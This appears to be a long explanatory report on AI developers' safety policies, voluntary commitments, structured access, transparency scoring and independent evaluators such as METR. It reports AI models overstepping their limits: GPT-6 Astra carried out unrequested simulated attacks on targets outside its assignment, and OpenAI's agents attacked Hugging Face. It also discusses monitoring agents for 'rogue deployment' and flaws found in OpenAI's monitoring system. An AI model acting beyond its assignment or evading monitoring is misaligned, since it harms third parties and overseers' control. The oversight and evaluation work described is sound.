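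METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the other eight signatories. Six had published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These include three Chinese companies and several developers known for open-weight models. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So 60% of the signatories had kept the part of the promise that is easiest to check.

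METR also compared the contents of the twelve policies.

| What the policy includes | Policies, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company follows its policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
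| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had all nine elements, while Cohere had four. The elements found in every policy are the ones that leave companies the most freedom in how to fulfil them. Full capability testing is the rarest element, although a threshold means little if weak tests make a model look less capable than it is. METR checked whether each element was present but did not assess its quality, so the count measures how far the format spread.

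The thresholds also differ. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a baseline without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The first two baselines stay fixed as AI improves, but Meta's could shift, because a model may no longer uniquely enable a scenario once a rival has released an equally capable one. GPT-2's staged release raised the same problem, when each version made the next look like a smaller step. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models, follow their own policies and reach opposite decisions.

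The companies' policies also address different harms. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many also cover the automation of AI research. Cohere's policy instead deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. This focus may be reasonable because people already suffer from these harms, but it means the count of twelve policies is a poor measure of how many companies are preparing for catastrophe.

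### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies with the most complete policies mostly belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how companies can implement frontier safety policies and gives members a channel for sharing information about risks. It also set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners to pay for outside research.

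At the end of 2024, those six companies were the Forum's only members. All of them are American, and only Meta was then publishing the weights of its leading models. Mistral AI and Stability AI, both known for open-weight releases, were not members, and neither was any Chinese developer. A small group of similar companies can build trust and agree on technical details more easily, but the Forum left out many of the developers that publish weights, which cannot be withdrawn once released. Companies that mainly host their models also have less reason to work out good practices for publishing weights.

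### How well companies kept their word to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies made a separate set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting weights and reporting publicly on safety. Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed check on developers' promises, examined what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

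Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored each company 0 or 1 on each indicator. A company scored 1 only if its own public documents, not leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments. A promise of "advancing privacy", for example, leaves unclear what a company must do to fulfil it.

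The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

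Protecting model weights was the weakest area. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and none had a full score. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. They describe three companies as meeting two of the three indicators. If the other two companies with any points met one each, the average is 16.7%, which fits the lower figure. This weakness is especially worrying for release decisions because a developer that can't protect its weights can't be sure of keeping a model restricted.

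A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because the companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But the scoring was generous elsewhere. A company that made no images or audio automatically met the indicators on labelling them, and Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

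Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. Membership directly accounts for only about three of the 34 percentage points between them, because it helped companies earn one of the 30 indicators, on sharing information about risks. The members were also large, prominent companies, and all six signed in the first round, in July 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, these companies may have promised largely what they were already doing. The study has no scores from before the commitments, which would help to settle this.

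Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more specific, that each apply to the companies it makes sense for, and that companies publish evidence of what they have done. They suggest a report six months after signing. The 2023 commitments had no monitoring mechanism, so four university researchers had to work out two years later what the companies had disclosed.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

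Anthropic had pledged to stop training or releasing models whenever safeguards fell short, one of the strongest commitments any developer had made. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that policy with version 3.0, which no longer includes the commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on all developers combined. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

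Anthropic's further reasons concerned expertise as much as competition. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty about the thresholds made its case weak. Federal policy had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need later might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes the level of security needed against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

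Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections, but the stronger security standard it once planned to meet is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike the documents it publishes with each new model, these reports include an overall assessment of risk and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Anthropic has since published the first report.

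Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, under certain conditions. It will delay such a model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that the model is safe, or if all its serious competitors can make such a case and it can't yet match them. Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pause by Anthropic would achieve least in that situation, if its argument is right, but the danger to everyone else would also be greatest. Both conditions also require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic judges that evidence itself.

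In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding, and some of them lost trust in the company when it dropped the pledge.

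Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company sends a costly and believable signal when it stops work, but would draw much less attention by reporting that the risk is too high and then justifying a release. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

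They came to view the update more favourably than they had at first, though, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it won't keep. They also say the old policy created a perverse incentive. Crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on the developer's expertise, because the company that interprets the test results also bears the consequences. Removing the penalty makes it easier for Anthropic to answer honestly, but an outside judge could have addressed the same problem without Anthropic giving up the pledge.

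Outsiders contributed a good deal to the policy but did not control it. METR supplied the original idea, and RAND supplied the security levels. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, reviewed an early draft of version 3.0. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes him as telling TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. Anthropic's board had the final decision, acting on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

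Version 3.0 guarantees an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic otherwise assesses its own work. Anthropic had already said that no established organisations or procedures existed for such reviews, though it planned to work towards them. In April 2026 it gave up a little control by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within its governance structure, to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. By July it had also said it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that its conditional promises don't cover, but this is a statement of intent that Anthropic could set aside without breaking a commitment.

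### Choosing who gets Mythos Preview and Astra

Developers' control over their models gives them a stronger claim to lead in restricting a model than in writing rules for the industry, because nobody else can narrow access so quickly. In 2026, for example, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to users it chose. METR tested an early version and estimated that it could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable for longer tasks, so its test could confirm that the model was unusually capable but not how capable.

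OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy, as quoted by METR, reserves this level for models that pose a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm "with no ready precedent", and requires safeguards even during development. Two days later, OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were due to get access within days. The general version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

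This is structured access, so OpenAI can still tighten its terms, and the people who defend computer systems can start work before attackers get the same tools. But OpenAI defined the Critical level, decided that Astra had reached it and picked the testers. A company chosen as a tester can find its own security holes early, while its competitors stay exposed, so a developer has an incentive to favour its customers and partners. Nothing here shows that OpenAI or Anthropic did so. To check, an outsider would need to see the selection criteria and which applicants were turned down.

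The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This matters for deciding who should have the unfiltered model, because even a well-meaning tester could cause harm with it. The institute published the result on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began.

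## Scientific scrutiny as the contribution of academic researchers

A government institute could test Astra before its release because it had access that most researchers never get. Academics claim a leading role for other reasons. They publish their methods, so other people can find mistakes. Universities employ lawyers, economists and philosophers alongside computer scientists, and they can study questions that bring a developer no revenue. Some advocates want universities to also train foundation models themselves, release them under rules worked out in public, and report what happens.

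Academics have so far contributed ideas for judging a release, measurements of what developers disclose, and models built in the open. They have had the most influence where they needed the least money and cooperation from companies.

### The marginal-risk framework

Early arguments about open weights often went unresolved. One side would show that a language model could describe dangerous pathogens, and the other would reply that the same information was on the internet. To help resolve such disputes, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. One of their worked cases is sexual imagery made from someone's photograph without that person's consent.

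1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst names the misuse, the people likely to commit it and their resources. Here they are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and they target both acquaintances and public figures.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* People had long made such images with Photoshop. A Telegram bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
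3. *Describe the existing defences.* Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across them. But the software runs on ordinary computers and has spread widely.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Users can train an open image model further to depict a particular person. Once someone shares the result, people with no expertise can use it. Closed developers can enforce safeguards, whereas users of open models can easily get around them. By 2024 there had been several real incidents.
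5. *Ask how easily society could defend itself.* Nobody can recall models that run on a phone or laptop. Authorities and platforms can still act against specially trained versions and against the images.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Better safeguards on future models won't affect those already released, and people can move to encrypted or anonymous platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk in this case. A developer can't solve the problem alone, because websites host the altered models and social platforms carry the images.

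The same steps gave a more reassuring result for software that finds security holes. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the new models too, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models wouldn't upset the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions look less safe now that OpenAI has rated Astra, a hosted model, "Critical" for cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla favours open models and its estimate isn't specific to cyberattacks, so we can't use it to predict when an open model will match Astra. The estimate is still a good reason to redo the 2024 analysis, starting with the assumptions listed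 at the sixth step.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models added risk. Insufficient evidence favours release if developers may release a model until somebody demonstrates an added risk, but it favours waiting if developers must first show that the added risk is small. The framework doesn't settle which standard should apply, and the choice matters most for open weights.

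It has other limits, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It provides no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, or to assess the downsides of withholding a model. It covers only threats that someone has thought of. It can also show that developers and platforms need to coordinate, but it can't make them do so.

Policymakers soon used the idea of marginal risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department for a report on open weights, which the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published in July 2024. The report assessed marginal risk and recommended that the government monitor open models for the time being instead of restricting them. Developers' safety policies make similar comparisons. Academics supplied this shared method, but developers choose different baselines, and the baseline determines the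 result.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders can use evidence about a release only if the developer discloses it. In 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton began scoring how much developers disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) defined 100 indicators, each worth one point: 32 on what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 33 on the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and 35 on its distribution and use. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model.

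A high score means that a company discloses a lot, not that its model is safe. Every indicator also counts equally, so publishing terms of use raises the score as much as publishing a risk evaluation.

Two researchers score each indicator independently and then discuss any disagreements. In the latest edition they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores, a much higher rate than in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. Companies see their provisional scores and can reply. All ten did so in 2023, and eight contested some scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the replies raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and AI21 Labs' score by 19. The process corrects errors, but it also rewards companies that can spare staff to reply.

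Six companies appear in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

There seems to be no 2026 edition yet. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian magazine report from 13 October, still treats the 2025 edition as current.

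Companies' average scores for openness rose sharply in 2024 and then fell back, partly because the researchers changed their method. For the first edition, they searched for public information themselves. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For the third, the researchers introduced 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept only nine unchanged.

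The mix of companies also changed. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only about 6 points, from 55 to 49, partly because the indicators became stricter. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22 and pulled the overall average down. The widely reported 17-point fall therefore greatly overstates the drop among companies scored in both years.

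Some companies did become more secretive, though. Wan and colleagues compared answers on topics covered in both editions. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024, but disclosed no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training dataset. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and no longer listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted, as it had for Llama 2. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined.

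Scoring companies probably changed some of their behaviour. Most of the companies in Wang and colleagues' study had published nothing about how they protected model weights. In the 2025 index, eight of thirteen companies disclosed their security measures. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to disclosures companies made for the index. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and almost all of its answers follow the format of the examples the researchers supplied.

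IBM and Writer, the two companies whose scores rose between 2024 and 2025, sell mainly to businesses, which often want to know how a supplier built its model before they rely on it. The index gave IBM and Writer a convenient way to provide that information. It had less influence on Meta and OpenAI, which fell from the top two places among the six long-running companies to the bottom two. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to reach high ones.

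A few parts of the overall score are more useful for release decisions than the score itself. Only four of the thirteen companies in 2025 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Seven disclosed thresholds for unacceptable risk, and seven described the stages of a release. Only IBM gave outsiders enough code and prompts to repeat a risk evaluation. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much a model's results depend on test answers in its training data.

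The index may influence companies more through governments than directly. According to Wan and colleagues, it influenced the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The researchers then aligned their 2025 indicators with the official template for that summary, so a later edition could show whether the legal requirement works better than a ranking.

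### BLOOM and later open models

BigScience was an ambitious attempt to show how researchers could build and release a large model in public. Its members trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that works in 46 human languages, on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French state. Hugging Face, a company, coordinated the work, so the project was not purely academic.

BigScience settled the terms of release before it had a finished model. Volunteers wrote an ethical charter, and a group working on law and ethics drafted the licence, which BigScience published in May 2022, about two months before it released the model, BLOOM. The licence prohibits some uses, such as giving medical advice, and requires anyone who shares a version of the model to pass on the same restrictions. BigScience let more people shape the rules than OpenAI had with GPT-2, and wrote them down earlier in the process,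 but it had little power to enforce them.

The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Bommasani et al.) scored BLOOMZ, a version of BigScience's BLOOM with further training. BLOOMZ received full marks for disclosing training methods and basic facts about the model, and 86% for disclosing the human labour behind its data, where the average was 17%. But it scored zero on both risks and measures to reduce them, where OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 57% and 60%. BigScience is therefore a good example of how to document the making of a model, but not its risks. The researchers may still have considered those risks, since the low scores show only that they hadn't published the information the indicators covered.

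Researchers have since built other models in the open. In 2025 a Swiss public consortium that includes the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich trained a model called Apertus on public supercomputers. Mozilla reports that the consortium released the model's weights, data and training code. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the same materials for Olmo 3 that November. These releases show that developers can publish far more than weights, at least for models well below the most capable.

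Few others have followed. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the training data information requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Among the thirteen companies in the 2025 transparency index, only IBM released code that let others train and run its model. IBM is also a useful example, and perhaps a more persuasive one to other companies, because it has customers and trade secrets to protect. The 2025 index leaves out universities and non-profits, so it can't show whether they do better.

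Smaller teams may get more help from the Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet. In 2024, researchers from universities, non-profits and companies compiled this guide to more than 250 tools and other resources, covering the whole process from choosing data to evaluating a model and picking a licence. It collects existing practices but doesn't test whether they work.

### Computing power

Money is the main limit on the working examples that academic researchers can provide. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices, based on 3.3 million hours of processor time. Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours on faster chips, which would cost about $13 million even at the earlier hourly price.

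The final training run accounts for only part of the cost of building a model. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its small Granite 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, cost about $10 million. The final pretraining run cost $2 million, data processing cost $4 million, and experiments and later training cost the rest. A university building even a small model to this standard would therefore need several times the usually quoted training cost.

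Most of the important models therefore come from companies. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), reporting on Stanford's annual AI Index, an API was the most common form of release among the models tracked in 2025, and very few developers shared their training code. Public supercomputers can narrow the gap, as they did for BLOOM and Apertus. Developers can also give researchers free use of their models, and five of the thirteen companies in the 2025 transparency index (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer) explained how they do so.

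Scarce computing power is a weaker objection to academics' other work. Kapoor and colleagues didn't have to train a model to write their framework, and the transparency index took eight researchers about a year. But universities can't easily test a proposed release practice on models with dangerous capabilities, where it matters most.

### Permission to test

Researchers who study a hosted model are also bound by its terms of service, which typically ban attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Safety researchers often have to make such attempts. A developer that can't tell a researcher from an attacker may close the researcher's account, and the researcher may fear being sued.

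Hosting also limits research in other ways. Kapoor and colleagues describe a study that simulated how people behave online, including their abusive comments, and so needed a model without safety filters. Developers also retire old models, so other scientists can't repeat experiments that used them. Neither limit applies to a model that researchers have downloaded.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, including several who work on the transparency index, proposed a safe harbour for researchers who test models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Developers would promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that developers couldn't protect only the researchers they liked. The proposal's weak point is that someone has to identify and exclude people who only claim to be researchers.

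In 2025, a larger group led by Longpre proposed a system for reporting flaws, based on how software companies handle security holes. Researchers would use a standard report that describes the flaw and how to reproduce it. Developers would run programmes that accept reports on a broad range of flaws and include a safe harbour for researchers. A shared centre would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, and companies that build products on a model also need the warning.

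Developers have adopted parts of this. The 2025 transparency index has seven indicators on monitoring after release. Three cover a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws), a process for disclosing flaws, and the developer's policy on legal action against good-faith testers. The other four cover user feedback, incidents and work with governments.

| Indicators met, out of 7 | Companies |
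| --- | --- |
| 7 | IBM |
| 6 | Writer |
| 5 | AI21 Labs, OpenAI |
| 4 | Amazon, Anthropic |
| 3 | Google, Mistral |
| 2 | Meta |
| 0 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI |

IBM's full score means it met all three indicators on testing. OpenAI got the point for its bug bounty, while Anthropic missed it because it hadn't published key terms of its scheme. For most of the other companies, the totals don't show which of the seven indicators they met. The index also doesn't measure the most distinctive part of the 2025 proposal, passing reports from one company to another.

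The effect of a zero score on researchers depends on how the company releases its model. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their weights, so researchers can test those models without an account and have less need of a safe harbour, though they may still have nowhere to send a report. xAI scored zero on a hosted model, so researchers depend on the company for both a safe harbour and somewhere to send a report.

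### Ties to industry

Academics have their own reasons to avoid offending AI companies. According to an earlier edition of the AI Index, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. A student who expects to apply to Google may hesitate to publish a harsh assessment of it. Nobody can count how many papers go unwritten for this reason.

The researchers behind the transparency index have such ties and disclose them. Percy Liang, a senior member of the team, advised Microsoft until May 2023 and co-founded Together AI, which hosts open models. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020. Kevin Klyman, who co-led the 2025 edition, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. Wan and colleagues state that the team had finalised all the scores by the time he took the job, that he took no further part, and that a colleague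 independently reviewed his contributions. The team also used a search tool built on Anthropic's Claude 4 to look for information about six companies, including Anthropic, though people checked everything it found.

The results show no obvious favouritism. Google's score fell by 6 points and Meta's by 29. The team also publishes its indicators and company reports so that others can challenge a score. Publishing them protects against bias better than a promise of impartiality does, but a reader checking the scores wouldn't notice if the researchers had avoided a question that would embarrass a company.

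The marginal-risk framework raises the same concern more directly. Four of its 25 authors worked for GitHub, Hugging Face, Meta or Mozilla's AI company, and two for EleutherAI. These organisations all build, host or promote open software or models. Their employees might be expected to ask for strong proof of harm before anyone restricts open weights, and a framework based on marginal risk can be used to demand it. But the same authors found that open models were making sexual imagery abuse considerably worse, a result inconvenient for several of their employers. Their industry experience may also have helped them describe how people use open models.

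Academics and company researchers may think more alike than their different employers would suggest. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers about publication norms, including which parts of their work researchers should share. Respondents generally wanted to encourage sharing without requiring it, and academics' answers did not differ significantly from those of people in industry. The survey predates ChatGPT, and opinions may have diverged since. If they haven't, adding academics to a group of company experts would help the group check evidence better but do little to broaden its range of opinions about which risks are worth taking.

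## Independence and access for outside evaluators

Developers have a stake in how people judge their release practices, and academics rarely see a powerful model before its release. Outside evaluators, organisations that test a developer's models or safety practices and that no developer owns or governs, try to combine independence with access. When OpenAI released GPT-2, nobody had the job of checking whether it had been as careful as it claimed. By November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had made agreements for outside organisations to work inside their companies. The value of these checks depends on how independent the evaluators are and how much they get to see.

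### What independence and access consist of

An evaluator can be independent in some respects and not in others.

- *Ownership.* No developer owns or governs the evaluator, and the evaluator has no stake in the developer. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company writes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess.
- *Payment.* The evaluator's income doesn't depend on what it finds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.
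- *Editorial control.* The evaluator decides what to publish and how to word it.
- *Choice of questions.* The evaluator decides what to investigate. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company describes outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. An evaluator with that task works on questions that the developer has largely chosen.
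- *Future employment.* The evaluator's staff aren't hoping for a job at the company they are judging. Companies have the opposite worry, that evaluators will take secrets to a rival. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

Access also has several parts. An evaluator may get only the finished model, or also earlier versions and versions without safeguards. It may or may not see internal material such as code, training data and records of what a model did. It may talk to any employee, only to those the developer has picked, or to nobody. It may have two days or several months to do the evaluation.

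Evaluators that rely on a developer for access often give up some independence to get more of it. To see confidential information, they have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which gives the developer influence over what they publish. If they want to be invited back, they have a reason not to embarrass the developer. The developer can also choose the evaluators it finds easiest to work with, so the published assessments could lean in its favour even if every evaluator were honest.

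Open-weight models largely avoid this problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the non-profit's past evaluations and notes which ones involved the developer. METR tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen in June 2025 without the companies' involvement, but tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers. However, evaluating a model after its weights are public is too late to affect the release, and the weights reveal little about how the company trained the model or uses it internally.

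### Short tests of a finished model

The oldest arrangement for outside evaluation is a short test just before release. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. The center cautioned that to judge the model reliably, it would need to test the final version and do its own further training on the model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* cites that caveat, describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and calls for formal arrangements with guaranteed access.

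By 2026 METR had better access but still lacked full control over what it published. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol that June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed these terms in a note on independence, which helps readers decide how far to trust the post. They still can't know whether METR would have written something different if it hadn't needed approval.

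Even a government can struggle to test the version of a model that is released. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before launch and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed the fix. But the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. Any test shortly before a launch has this weakness. If the evaluator finds a problem, the developer changes the model or its safeguards, and someone has to test again while the company is waiting to release.

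### Assessing the company

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For a pilot review in 2025, METR had access to existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. For this review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this material can catch unsupported claims, but Anthropic decided what METR would review because it wrote the report.

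In May 2026 METR published a more ambitious assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals instead of at each launch. METR asked whether AI agents inside the participating companies could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into three parts:

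1. *Means.* What harmful actions could the agents take?
2. *Motive.* Might they attempt such actions?
3. *Opportunity.* Could they succeed, given the company's safeguards?

To answer these questions, METR tested public models and models the companies shared with it. It also used public documents, information from the companies, and the results of an exercise in which testers worked inside a developer. OpenAI was one of the companies that answered METR's questionnaire.

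This format gives METR more control over the questions, covers models that a company may never release, and removes the pressure of a launch date. But it still relies on what the companies chose to share, and a developer would need a separate test to decide whether a model due out in June is ready, since the report covers agents in February and March.

### Working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit went to OpenAI to investigate. They initially had two days on site, and further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. More documents would have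 helped them little without more time.

In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the company devices they used stayed there.

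The two researchers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find problems a developer has missed. It also shows that little of this work may reach the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose what it had removed.

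METR had much longer at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. It got data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

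Part of this finding depended on inside access. Using Anthropic's own index of test results, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR explained that its own estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. An evaluator with access only to public models would have underestimated the change.

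Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, and argued that publishing the details would have revealed commercially sensitive information and shown other developers how to speed up.

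McCandlish is describing independence of judgement. METR seems to have had that, since it published a conclusion that was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, but it did not have full editorial control.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that day, promising "employee-like access". Six days later, an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum also cited posts by the heads of SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as industry calls for embedded evaluators.

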